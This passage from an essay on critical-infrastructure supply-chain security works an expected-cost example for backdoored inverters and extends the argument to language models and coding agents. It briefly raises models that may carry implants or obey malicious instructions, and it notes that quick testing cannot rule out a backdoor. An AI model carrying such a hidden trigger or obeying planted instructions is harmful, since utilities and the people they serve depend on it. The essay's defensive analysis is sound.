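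Defenders should do the easiest work first. Changing a factory password or taking a controller off the public internet can take an afternoon, and might have stopped the attacks on American water utilities in July. Defenders should then limit what a person, device or model can do once inside. They should usually wait until suspect equipment wears out before replacing it, unless it controls something whose failure would be intolerable.

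The best argument for excluding suspect suppliers early applies to new purchases. Hardening takes years, and as it closes the ordinary routes into a system, an implant becomes more valuable to an attacker. By then, the utility may be unable to afford to replace equipment it bought when an implant hardly mattered.

Suppose the town is buying inverters that will last 20 years, and it thinks there is a 1% chance that they contain an implant able to cut the power directly. The implant would have a 60% chance of working, and a power failure would cost £10 million. With the network as it is now, the implant adds about £14,000 of expected harm if a state attacks. Once the town has built its internal barriers, this rises to about £54,000, because the barriers block most of the state's other routes to the equipment.

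If the barriers take five years to build and a single attack is equally likely in any of the 20 years, the average is about £44,000. An official who considered only today's network would pay up to £14,000 extra for inverters from a trusted supplier, but a premium three times as large would be worth paying. The right time to be strict about inverters is therefore before the network is secure, even though most of the budget should go on securing it.

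The same argument is much weaker for a language model that drafts letters, because the utility can reconsider its supplier each time it replaces the model. The argument is stronger for organisations that run models on isolated networks or use coding agents. They may already have closed most ordinary routes of attack, so they have reason to consider suppliers now. If they still want the cheaper model, they can limit its permissions and have people check its work.

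Governments, unlike a single town, also have to consider how many utilities buy the same equipment. Each utility that buys the cheapest inverter takes on a small risk, but if hundreds buy the same one, a single implant could affect them all on the same day. No utility has much reason to pay extra to prevent that. A national regulator can limit how much of the grid depends on one manufacturer without taking engineers away from patching, provided that it helps poorer utilities pay the higher price.

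Testing is a partial alternative to a ban. CNAS (2026) recommended that the US Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese AI system within 72 hours of its release, and set good practice for cloud companies that test and host models from untrusted developers. Three days would be enough to discover that a model writes insecure code or obeys malicious instructions, which utilities need to know, but not to rule out an implant. A reassuring assessment could do harm if it led a utility to give the model control of its pumps.
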